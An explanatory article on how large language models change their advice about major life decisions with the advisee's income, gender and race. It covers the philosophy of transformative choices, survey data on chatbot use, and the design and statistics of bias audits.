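# How large language models vary their advice on major life decisions with the advisee's income, gender and race

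## Big decisions, and why advice about them matters for inequality

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer the same question about a major life decision differently when only the background of the person seeking advice changes. Sometimes the recommendation changes, and sometimes only the reasons for it do.

Ngangoue, Schotter and Wang (2026) found both effects in *Life's Big Decisions in the Age of AI*, where they sent ChatGPT requests that varied the social and economic background of the advisee, the real or invented person who needs the advice. The working paper *AI Financial Advice* found something similar for questions about money. It compared how much of their investments GPT-5.2, a model from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, advised men and women to put into stocks. Two-thirds of the difference arose because men and women wrote different requests, and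 the other third came from the gender label itself.

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. They then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, so that it responds to questions as an assistant would. To produce an answer, it repeatedly computes the probabilities, draws a token according to them and adds it to the text.

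The prompt is the text from which the model starts. It holds the user's question, anything the user has mentioned about themselves, the earlier conversation, and often instructions or stored notes that the chatbot's software adds out of sight. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, … yₙ for the tokens of the answer. The probability of the whole answer is then

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

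and x appears in every factor. A student who writes "my mother cleans offices" in place of "my mother is a surgeon" can therefore change the odds of any word in the reply. The change may be negligible, or it may be enough to turn "apply to a four-year college" into "look at the community college first". No programmer needs to have written a rule about mothers' jobs; it is enough that the training text associates the two kinds of family with different futures. Chance plays a part too. Two identical requests can bring two different replies, so one pair of differing answers proves little.

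### What makes a decision big

Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, suggested that decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, fits only ordinary, middle-sized decisions, just as Newton's laws hold for middle-sized objects but break down for the very small and the very large. Small decisions are those where nothing favours one option over another. Big decisions are "core-affecting" and "irrevocable" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*). They affect the beliefs and desires that make someone who they are, and they cannot be undone.

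One of her cases is a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring after having theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring just as he had feared, and was happy. The man before the birth and the man after it would disagree about whether he chose rightly, and it is hard to say whose judgment should count.

L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) contains the best-known version of the problem. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative when it teaches a person something they could have learned in no other way. Her example, retold in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is tasting durian. Someone who has only heard that the fruit smells of dead rats doesn't know what eating it is like, or whether they will enjoy it. An experience is personally transformative when it changes a person's core preferences, values or goals. On Paul's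 account, becoming a parent is transformative in both ways.

Each kind of change causes trouble for the usual method of deciding, which is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A $100 bet with an even chance of winning $105 has an expected value of 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100, or $2.50, so a person who maximises expected value takes it. Someone deciding whether to have a child may have decent estimates of the probabilities but have trouble with the values. The person cannot know the values in advance if these depend on what parenthood is like, and they may change once the child arrives, because the parent will want different things.

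Paul's critics think she overstates this. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience that nobody can describe. Looking is plainly reasonable, so other people's reports can justify a choice without conveying what the experience is like. Paul replies that a person who relies on such reports is not choosing on the basis of what their own life would be like, and that an authentic choice requires them to assign the values themselves. Richard Pettigrew would go further and collect figures on how people's preferences changed after a given experience, then weight each possible future preference by its likelihood.

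Sarah Moss's work on probability raises a difficulty for using figures about a group to advise one person. Suppose half of all people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one, or who hasn't decided, cannot take one half as her own chance, because she has to know which group she belongs to. An adviser may therefore have good reason to ask who the advisee is, and advice that varies with background is not wrong for that reason alone. A family's savings are relevant to how much debt a student can safely take on, but much less clearly to whether the student would enjoy studying history.

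A big decision is a choice that is hard to reverse and may change the chooser's life and values. Marriage, parenthood and enlistment easily fit this definition. Buying a home or starting a business fits less well because the owner can sell, though often at a loss and after years of living differently.

People seek advice on such choices because few make the same one often enough to learn from their own mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *How people make life's biggest decisions* explains that they can learn from others who have already faced it. It also describes ways to lower the risk, such as taking small, reversible steps first or putting a safety net in place, like securing housing before emigrating. These methods take time and money, so people with little of either probably rely more on advice. They may also have less advice available. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated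 Consequential Decisions*, argues that disadvantaged people often have fewer trusted guides and less room to experiment, and that mistakes harm them more.

It is disputed whether a chatbot can help with such a choice at all. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (2026), a philosophy paper in the journal *Synthese*, accepts that AI can make easy choices quicker and more accurate, but holds that it cannot supply the knowledge missing from transformative choices and so cannot make them rational. Ji worries that a ranking or a probability makes such a future look more settled than it is. A person may then drift into a path that the system presented as realistic while believing that they chose it. If these arguments are right, a chatbot's recommendation on marriage or enlistment cannot rest on knowledge of how this person's life would go. It may instead rest on generalisations about people who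 resemble the advisee.

### Advice from people like oneself

People tend to know, and take advice from, people like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. A welder's daughter considering college probably knows more welders than professors. Her relatives and neighbours can tell her a lot about the trades, but they may know little about college except what it costs. Ngangoue and colleagues start from the problem that if friends and neighbours mostly made the same choice, their advice may be only to do the same.

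Local advice is still useful. In Moss's terms, the neighbours belong to the right group, and their reports tell the daughter something about how a choice turns out for someone with her means. But they have no report of life in the social group she might move into. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how hard it is for members of one social group to convey to outsiders what belonging to it is like. It uses Elizabeth Barnes's example of Pip, the poor boy who becomes a gentleman in *Great Expectations* and could not have explained his new life to his earlier self.

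A chatbot might give the welder's daughter some of the information her neighbours cannot. Its training text includes accounts by surgeons, soldiers, and people who left college or returned to it at forty, and she can question it for as long as she likes. But that text also contains a lot of evidence about which kinds of people usually make which choices. If the model picks up on her father's trade, it could steer her towards the choice her neighbours would have recommended, and the advice would carry more authority because it seems to come from outside.

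Confirmatory advice supports the choice that people in the advisee's group already tend to make. Disconfirming advice prompts the advisee to reconsider that choice. Neither kind is good or bad in itself. For example, encouraging a doctor's son to go to university is confirmatory, and so is encouraging a labourer's son to skip it.

### How position passes from parents to children

Social stratification is the lasting ranking of groups in a society by income, wealth, education and standing. Socioeconomic status (SES) is a person's own position by income, wealth, education and occupation. The ranking lasts partly because parents pass their position on to their children, and much of this happens through big decisions.

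Decisions about housing and education can carry inequality from one generation to the next. Parents who can afford a home in an expensive district often get a better-funded school with it, particularly in the United States, where local property taxes pay for a large part of public schooling. If the house gains value, they can borrow against it for tuition or to help their child with the deposit on a first home. The child finishes college with less debt, earns more and buys in a similar district. A child of renters may face the same decisions without that reserve and with nobody in the family who has been to college. Although nobody has barred the second child from anything, a series of choices that are each sensible given the money available leaves the two families about as far apart as before.

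Advice is only one influence on those choices, and even the best adviser does not pay a student's tuition. A hypothetical example shows how advice could still matter. Suppose that in one town, 70 of every 100 young people from richer families would go to college, compared with 30 of every 100 from poorer families, and that an adviser can change the decisions of 10 in every 100.

- Confirmatory advice to both groups makes it 80 and 20, and the gap grows from 40 to 60.
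- Disconfirming advice to both makes it 60 and 40, and the gap shrinks to 20.
- Confirmatory advice to the poorer group and disconfirming advice to the richer one, the combination that Ngangoue and colleagues report for ChatGPT, makes it 60 and 20. The gap is still 40, with fewer students from either group.

So the effect on inequality depends on what both groups hear, and on which choice actually pays.

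The number of people who receive the advice also matters. In a note to *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit points out that marrying is rare in any one life but common across a population, so institutions can also ask how incentives might influence such decisions. She was not writing about chatbots, but their advice also reaches a whole population. A neighbour with a prejudice about who belongs at college advises a handful of people, while a popular model with a slight bias of the same kind could repeat it to millions.

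### How many people ask

Enough people now use chatbots for differences in their advice to matter in practice. About half of US adults use them, and roughly a quarter do so daily, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which reports a February Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people. One in ten had turned to a chatbot for emotional support. Among adults under 30, the share was one in five, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Many people choose a college, a career or a partner before they turn 30.

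Asking AI for advice is more common among young people. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media. That figure covers advice of any sort, and how much people used AI varied widely. Nearly half of the young people in the United States, Britain and Canada had used it no more than a few times in the past month. In a 2025 survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media, about a third of US teenagers said they had discussed important or serious matters with an AI companion instead of a person, according to The Star's *A third of teens prefer AI 'companions' to people, survey shows* (2025).

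Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of US adults use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these, 53% use it for advice on difficult situations with other people, or about one US adult in seven. People also commonly ask AI about money. MIT Sloan reports that researchers asked 1,000 people to write requests to an AI financial adviser, and about half had recently used AI for financial advice or information.

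Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that people in their teens and twenties "don't really make life decisions without asking ChatGPT what they should do" (TechRadar, *Altman says Gen Z uses ChatGPT for life decisions*). Altman has a commercial interest in this claim, and usage data only partly support it. Marketplace (2025) reported that OpenAI's own research that year found "practical guidance" to be the largest use of ChatGPT, but that category is broad enough to include workout plans.

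The closest count of how often people ask a chatbot about big decisions comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), its researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from distinct users, and used an automatic classifier to find those in which people asked what they themselves should do. Roughly 38,000 qualified, or 6%. Of these, 27% were about health, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. They include questions about whether to take a job or move halfway across the country, but also about how to talk to a crush, so big decisions must account for less than 6% of the conversations. Claude's users are also not representative of the public.

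Some of those users told Claude that they had come to it because they could not reach or afford a professional. Only 22% mentioned having sought support elsewhere, though others may have done so without saying so. Anthropic could not tell from the transcripts whom people would have asked instead. This matters a great deal for inequality, because a chatbot's answer may be the only advice available to a student with nobody else to ask, while a student with a counsellor and two graduate parents can compare it with what they say.

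## How researchers test whether advice depends on who is asking

An advice audit is an experiment in which researchers send a model matched requests that differ only in who the advisee is, and compare the answers. A consistent gap is a supply-side difference, meaning that the model answers the same request differently for different groups. Records of real conversations are a poor guide to such differences because the groups may also ask for different things. Students from richer families, for example, may hear more about universities because they ask more about them.

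### From housing tests to chatbots

Paired testing is much older than language models. *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) dates it to the 1950s, when scholars and community groups began to test housing agents for racial discrimination. In a paired test, two trained people, usually one white and one from a minority, separately contact the same agent. They claim equivalent incomes and households, follow the same script, and independently record what the agent offered them. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) reports the results of more than 8,000 such tests in 28 US metropolitan areas.

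Agents are inconsistent, and one may forget to mention a vacant flat to one tester but remember it with the next. Turner and colleagues therefore took the share of tests in which the white tester did better and subtracted the share in which the minority tester did better. Tests of language models need the same precaution. If a model recommends an option to a given advisee 65% of the time, two identical requests will produce different recommendations in about 45 of every 100 pairs (2 × 0.65 × 0.35).

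Two human testers also differ in ways that training cannot remove. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided this problem by using invented résumés instead of people. They sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%. Because the names were assigned at random, they must have caused the gap. The experiment could not show who would have got the job, or at what wage.

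Language models have made this design very cheap to run. For *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024) sent 395,200 requests to four versions of ChatGPT in about a day, for $107.60. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites the older résumé experiments as the source of its use of names. Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) say in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* that they modelled their requests for housing advice on paired testing.

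### The steps of an audit

Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, followed the usual sequence, which their study illustrates well.

1. **Write the request.** They wrote short descriptions of school students, each followed by a question with four possible answers. One question offered a range from joining the workforce to attending a good university.
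2. **Fix the relevant facts.** A typical description gave a grade average of 2.8, attendance of 88% and one extracurricular activity, whoever the student was.
3. **Vary one attribute.** They replaced the words "a student" with a label for one of 14 groups, such as low-income students or Hispanic boys.
4. **Repeat.** They wrote ten variations of each description and sent each version once to each of six models. A trial with one model had shown that its answers agreed well from run to run (a correlation of 0.89).
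5. **Score.** Each answer was a single letter, which they converted to a number from 1 to 4.
6. **Compare.** They subtracted the average score for "a student" from the average score for each group.

Combining 15 profiles, 9 levels of detail, 10 kinds of decision, 10 variations and 3 questions produced 40,500 requests per model and 243,000 in all.

The second step has a large effect on the result. The average gap between a group and the control was 0.19 points on the four-point scale when the descriptions were vague, and 0.07 when they gave concrete grades and attendance. An audit that gives the model little information mostly measures the model's default assumptions. The gap it finds may be about right for a user who types one line but too large for one who explains their situation at length.

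### What each design choice can hide

The simplest cue about who is asking is a label, such as a stored note that the user is a Black man. A label leaves little doubt about the user's group and adds almost no other information. But few people introduce themselves that way, and a model may respond to the label as it would to an obvious fairness test.

A name is more natural, but it carries information besides race. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) collected about 152,000 judgments of names from 11,530 people, who associated Black and Hispanic names with less education, lower income and a lower social class than white names. Bertrand and Mullainathan had checked for this problem by comparing callbacks for each name with the education of mothers who chose it, and found little relationship. Crabtree and colleagues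 object that employers act on their impression of who has a name, which may differ from who actually has it. Some names also signal race less clearly. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) found that people were less likely to perceive a name as Black if it was more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers, as Jalen and Nia are.

Models can also fail to infer a user's race from a name. When Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it answered "Black" for 99% of prompts with a Black label but for only 9% to 36% of those with a Black-associated name, depending on the list of names. So when an audit based on names finds no gap, the model may not have inferred the user's group. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports less net bias in most models when names replaced labels in the same decisions, which fits this explanation but doesn't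 prove it.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, by Tonneau and colleagues, is the most serious challenge to audits that use a single cue. It covers 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice, with race signalled by a label, a name, a dialect or an earlier conversation. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues produced racial gaps in opposite directions that were unlikely to be due to chance. The direction of the gap found with a single cue differed from the direction found with the majority of cues in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender, although the majority is not necessarily right. An audit that used only names or only labels shows how a model responds to those cues, but its result may not extend to the group as a whole.

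A prompt can come from the advisee or from someone describing the advisee as a case. Geiger and colleagues wrote their salary question from both the new employee's and the employer's side. On average, GPT-4 suggested an opening figure $22,907 higher to the employee than to the employer. Changing the pronouns moved the figure by about $1,060 on average across all versions. Some of the larger gap is reasonable, because employers and employees want different things from a negotiation. But it is a reason for caution in applying results from a counsellor's case file to students who ask for themselves. Adamczyk and colleagues used only case files, and gave the model the persona of a school counsellor with 15 years of experience.

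The form of the answer limits what a test can show. A forced choice is easy to score and compare, but it hides the model's reasons and prevents it from asking a question first, as a good adviser might. A ranking reveals more than a single choice but is still limited to the options on the researchers' list. Open text lets the model ask questions, give reasons and suggest other options, but it is much harder to score. Models can also behave differently when they are free to write at length, although Tonneau and colleagues cite other work in which the cue about who was asking mattered just as much for open answers.

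Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, combined two of these forms. They first collected open-ended advice on job negotiations and used it to list 25 things to negotiate, which models then ranked in a second experiment. They stated the gender outright in the first experiment but implied it with names and pronouns in the second. A finding that appears in both experiments therefore looks more reliable, but when the results differ, it is hard to tell whether the cue or the form of the answer was responsible.

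Researchers can compare the advice each group receives with the advice given to a control profile, which mentions no group. If a model says less about university to low-income students than to high-income students, the control can show whether it is discouraging the first group, encouraging the second, or both. But a model may assume a group even when none is stated. Two of the three models that Tonneau and colleagues tested guessed that nearly every such user was white, while GPT-5.2 answered "unknown". Adding a sentence to a prompt can also change the answer, whatever the sentence says. In the salary audit by Geiger and colleagues, the control left out the line in which employees gave their pronouns, and eight of the ten largest pronoun gaps involved that control. One remedy is to add an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the control.

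Changing one attribute at a time keeps an audit small. Crossing attributes, so that every income appears with every race and gender, shows whether they combine in unexpected ways. Adamczyk and colleagues crossed race with gender but not with income, so their data cannot show whether advice to a low-income Black girl differs from what the separate gaps for income, race and gender would predict. Crossing all three would have taken 32 profiles (four incomes, four races and two genders), plus a control.

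### Measuring the gap

In a hypothetical test, a researcher asks a model 400 times whether a certain high-school senior should enlist in the army. Half the requests describe a low-income family and half a high-income one. The model recommends enlistment in 130 of the 200 low-income requests and 90 of the 200 high-income requests.

The simplest measure is the difference in recommendation rates:

D = p₁ − p₂ = 130/200 − 90/200 = 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20

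or 20 percentage points. Another 400 runs would give a slightly different figure. The standard error estimates how much D would vary from one such experiment to the next:

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂] = √[0.2275/200 + 0.2475/200] ≈ 0.049

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which here gives a range of about 10 to 30 points. Intervals built this way contain the true gap in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. This one excludes zero, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gap.

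The odds ratio compares odds instead of rates. The odds of a recommendation are the number of runs with it divided by the number without it:

OR = (130/70) ÷ (90/110) ≈ 1.86 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 2.3

with a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 3.4. A value of 1 would mean no difference. It is easy to misread 2.3 as "2.3 times as likely", but the ratio of the two rates is only 0.65/0.45, or 1.4. An odds ratio can also make a tiny change look large, since a rise from 1% to 2.2% gives nearly the same figure. It is best read next to the rates themselves.

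The difference from control, the measure that Adamczyk and colleagues used, is

Δ = (average for the group) − (average for the control)

Suppose the model also recommends enlistment in 90 of 200 runs when the prompt mentions no income. Then Δ is 20 points for the low-income student and zero for the high-income one, so the whole gap comes from how the model advises the low-income student. If it recommended enlistment in 110 of those runs instead, mentioning income would raise the rate by 10 points for the low-income student and lower it by 10 points for the high-income one.

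Rankings need another measure. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of options and d is the difference between an option's two ranks. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. Say the model ranks five paths for the low-income student: enlistment, community college, an apprenticeship, a four-year college and full-time work. For the high-income student, enlistment and the four-year college change places. Each moves by three ranks, so Σd² is 18 and ρ is 1 − 108/120, or 0.1. A single swap has nearly erased the correlation, though the number gives no hint of which options moved. The measure can also relate gaps in advice to some outside quantity. Samad and colleagues, for instance, compared how often a model recommended each postcode with the share of its residents who were Black.

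When attributes are crossed, regression can separate their effects. For the enlistment question, with L equal to 1 for a low-income student and W equal to 1 for a woman, the equation would be

recommendation rate = β₀ + β₁L + β₂W + β₃(L × W)

The income gap is β₁ for men and β₁ + β₃ for women, so the interaction coefficient, β₃, is the difference between the two gaps.

Bertrand and Mullainathan's figures show how this works and how hard interactions are to measure. Better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black-sounding ones. With B for a Black-sounding name and Q for a better résumé,

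callback rate (%) = 8.50 − 2.31B + 2.29Q − 1.78(B × Q)

A better résumé therefore helped applicants with Black-sounding names by 1.78 points less. But the 95% interval calculated from the study's counts runs from about −4.8 to 1.3 points, so the true interaction could be zero. The interaction's standard error is twice that of the overall racial gap, so measuring it as precisely would have taken about four times as many résumés. Audits that report no interaction between race and income may have been too small to detect one.

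### The same recommendation for different reasons

All of these measures would miss a model that recommends enlistment to both students but tells one that the army will help pay for college and the other that it will make him a leader. To catch this, researchers have to turn the text into something they can count. For example, they can list the possible reasons, mark which ones each answer contains, and compare the rates as they do for recommendations.

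Born and colleagues used software to extract 139,151 phrases naming things to negotiate from 6,000 open answers, grouped phrases with similar meanings, and checked the groups by hand. They also asked 500 US adults how strongly each of the 25 terms in their later ranking experiment was associated with a breadwinner or a caregiver. The gaps between the advice given to men and women correlated strongly with these ratings (a rank correlation of −0.71). Because outsiders rated the terms, the researchers did not have to decide for themselves which advice was stereotyped.

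Another approach is to measure how much information an answer contains. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, took real questions from sites such as Reddit and Quora, added the asker's gender, and compared the replies on this measure. They also had another language model judge the replies. On most individual questions either men or women got the better reply, but these differences cancelled out, so the two fared about equally on average across a whole category, such as education or jobs.

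Differences in advice between groups can cancel out when averaged across many questions, but they can still matter because a person usually asks only one. Researchers can instead average the size of each gap, ignoring its direction. Chance alone will make this average greater than zero, so they need to compare it with a baseline, such as the gap between two batches of identical requests. If they use a model to judge the advice, they also need to check its scores, because it may share the bias under study. They can remove the advisee's group from the text before the model sees it and compare a sample of its scores with human ones.

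### Many comparisons at once

A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. Researchers often call a result significant when p is below 0.05. If they make 20 independent comparisons and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Adamczyk and colleagues made 756 comparisons, which at this threshold would produce about 38 false alarms on average even if the model treated every group the same.

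The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Born and colleagues used it, and Geiger and colleagues went further than their tests strictly required. It makes even one false alarm unlikely, at the price of missing some real gaps. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

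p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) × q

and accepts the first k results, where q is the tolerated share. With p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.30 and q at 0.05, it accepts four results. Bonferroni, with a threshold of 0.01, accepts one. After applying Benjamini–Hochberg, Adamczyk and colleagues still had 111 significant gaps out of 756, far more than chance would explain.

Researchers can easily try another wording of a prompt, and they may be tempted to keep only the one that shows a gap between groups. Statistical corrections can't account for comparisons that go unreported. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that researchers declare in advance which comparisons belong together and disclose the prompts they abandoned.

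### Why 200 runs are not 200 tests

The interval of 10 to 30 points in the enlistment example is calculated as if every run were a separate piece of evidence. The runs are separate in that each starts afresh, but all 200 runs for a profile use the same model and wording. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating repeated answers to one prompt like answers from different people makes intervals too narrow.

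The 200 runs give a good measure of the model's response to that one wording. Increasing them to 20,000 per profile would shrink the interval to about one point either side of the estimate, but would not show whether a request that began "My nephew is thinking about the army" would reverse the gap.

A better design spends the same 400 runs on 20 wordings, with ten runs per profile for each. The researcher calculates the gap dᵢ for each wording and treats the 20 gaps as the data:

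SE = √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))]

where d̄ is the average gap and n is 20. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives this formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for two advisees. Because both profiles share each wording, anything in the wording that raises or lowers both rates equally drops out. Suppose the average gap is still 20 points and the gaps have a standard deviation of 30. The standard error is then 30/√20, or 6.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 34 (with a multiplier of 2.09, because there are only 20 gaps). The result survives, but it is less certain than it first appeared.

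The correction can be much larger than this. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such calculations, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for cases in which the proper standard error was more than three times the usual one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses another remedy, resampling whole questions. It repeatedly draws a new set of questions from the originals, keeping all the paraphrases of a question together, and records how much the result changes. Bertrand and Mullainathan faced the same problem because they sent several résumés to each employer and many résumés shared a first name. They checked that their gap remained significant when they allowed for either kind of overlap.

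### Why income is not like race

Tonneau and colleagues chose questions whose right answer does not depend on race or gender, such as whether an employer is breaking the law by not paying overtime, so they could count any gap between groups as bias. This rarely works for income, because income changes what the advisee can afford. Army pay and later help with tuition are worth more to a student whose parents cannot pay for college. The 20-point gap in the enlistment example could result from this difference in financial need, or from a stereotype that the army is the natural place for poor people.

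Geiger and colleagues made a similar distinction in their statistics. They tested the hypothesis that gender has no effect. They also estimated the size of the effects of the applicant's university and field of study, which employers may legitimately consider, without assuming that these effects should be zero. Like university and field of study, income is usually a legitimate consideration, although part of its effect may still be prejudice.

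A researcher can test whether affordability explains the gap by running a follow-up audit that keeps the two family backgrounds but gives both students a full scholarship, the same savings and no relatives who depend on their earnings. Housing researchers similarly assign both testers enough income for the home. If the gap falls from 20 points to 2, affordability probably explained most of it. If it falls only to 15, the model is relying on something else that it associates with low-income families.

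Stating the same finances for both advisees also helps researchers test for the effect of race. Names suggest class as well as race, so a racial gap found by varying names may be partly an income gap. Even if a gap remains when the finances match, people can disagree about whether it is unfair. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that calling an action discriminatory partly means judging it unfair, which requires an account of what race means in a society and how people ought to be treated in light of it.

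## How a model forms a picture of the person asking

An audit can show that a model advises two people differently, but not how a word in the prompt led to a different recommendation. The model may first infer something about the user, such as that they are probably poor or probably a woman, or the word may change the answer directly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* calls the full set of a model's inferences about the user the "user model". Fixing the advice requires knowing which happened, because correcting a wrong inference about the user helps only if the advice depended on it.

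### Where the cues come from

A model can pick up cues about the advisee from several places:

- facts that the user states, such as "I'm a single mother" or "my parents can't help with tuition"
- names and pronouns, including a name that the software copies from the user's account
- dialect and phrasing
- the subjects the user raised earlier in the conversation
- stored memories of earlier chats, user profiles, and connected accounts such as email

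People often reveal their class indirectly. In a sample conversation from *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), a 57-year-old clerical worker in Serbia asks which short certificates would raise his pay fastest. He never calls himself working class, but his interest in short, affordable courses suggests it. A model can hardly ignore that information, because an adviser would need it to answer him well.

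Some cues affect a model's answers far more than others. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of conveying a user's age, gender or race to seven models, using about 10.5 million answers. When users stated the attribute in their own message, answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of the 24 combinations of task and attribute tested. The number fell to nine when the cue came from real earlier conversations, and to one when the software's hidden instructions gave the user's name. The researchers suggest that a model may treat a stated identity as a request for tailored advice, even if it has no bearing on the question.

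Models often miss the subtler cues. In tests by Tonneau and colleagues, GPT-5.2 guessed that the user was Black for about 10% of requests in African American English, and for under 2% of requests that followed a real conversation with a Black user. Its salary advice depended more on this guess than on the cue. GPT-5.2 recommended a starting salary about $1,240 higher when it guessed that the user was Black rather than white. After allowing for that guess, the researchers found no significant effect of the race they had tried to signal.

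There is good evidence that wording can also affect advice directly, without the model inferring who the user is. OLMo 2, a small open model, never identified users of African American English as Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models.

### The same question after different conversations

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether models' answers change with the way real people write. They added the same questions to the end of 8,011 conversations that 1,396 people had held with various chatbots, then had Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answer them. The questions covered medical advice, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. None of the answers should have depended on who was asking, and a doctor checked this for the medical questions.

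The researchers called a model sensitive to a group on a question if its answers to that group differed significantly from its answers to a reference group. Comparing Black users with white users and women with men, they found sensitivity on more than half of the questions in some domains, where chance alone would produce about 5%. For the same symptoms, both models tended to recommend a doctor's visit to most non-white groups more often than to white users. They were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits. They also recommended lower salaries to non-white users than to white users with the same qualifications, but the largest average gap was just over $400 a year.

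The effects can be both this common and small because any detectable difference counts as sensitivity. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers measured the probability of "yes", so a shift from 52% to 54% could count even though nearly every user would receive the same answer. They also selected the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence has the most effect.

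Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, largely repeated the test with three other models, added 26,521 conversations from a second collection, and recorded the answers that users would see. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the gap between the furthest-apart groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. On the other questions, the largest gap was about 5 percentage points. Individual conversations moved the recommended salary much more, by up to $20,000.

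The topic of the earlier conversation predicted these differences better than the user's background did. Llama 3.1 recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel, and lower ones after conversations about budget travel or job hunting. The researchers who ran the second collection gave most participants their opening question, so someone who asked about budget travel was not necessarily short of money. The model may still have taken budget travel as a sign of low SES, but neither study recorded users' incomes, so the data could not show this.

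Topics can still produce gaps between groups, because groups talk about different things. Women and non-binary people more often discussed gender and LGBTQ identity, and the models gave more liberal answers to political questions after such conversations. This makes supply-side and demand-side differences harder to separate, because everyone asks the same final question but the model's answer also depends on what they chose to talk about before it.

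Results for age differ between studies, so a single test is limited evidence. Kearney and colleagues found lower salary recommendations for older users, while Neplenbroek and colleagues found slightly lower ones for younger users. Weeber and colleagues found that older users received recommendations up to $5,000 higher, but only when the prompt stated their age.

### Looking for the estimate inside the model

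In 2024, researchers tried to read a chatbot's estimate of its user from the numbers inside the model. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, studied LLaMa2Chat-13B, which is now several generations old. At each layer of its calculation, that model represents every token as a list of 5,120 numbers. A probe is a simple formula that researchers train to predict something from such a list, for example whether the user has a low SES. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

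p = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀)

Here the x's are the model's numbers, the θ's are the weights, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe works on new conversations, the model's numbers must contain information about the user's SES.

To train the probes, the researchers needed conversations with users whose background they knew. They had few real ones, so they used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to generate 13,900. The best probes identified the user's gender in 94% of the conversations held back for testing, education in 96%, socioeconomic status in 97% and age in 98%.

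Next, the researchers changed the estimate while leaving the user's words alone. They did this by adding to the model's numbers:

new x = x + Nv

where v is the direction that a probe associates with, say, high SES, and N sets the strength of the push. For each attribute they put 30 questions to the model twice, pushing the estimate in opposite directions. GPT-4 then tried to tell which answer belonged to which kind of user. It succeeded on 29 of the 30 questions for SES, 28 for gender, and all 30 for age and for education.

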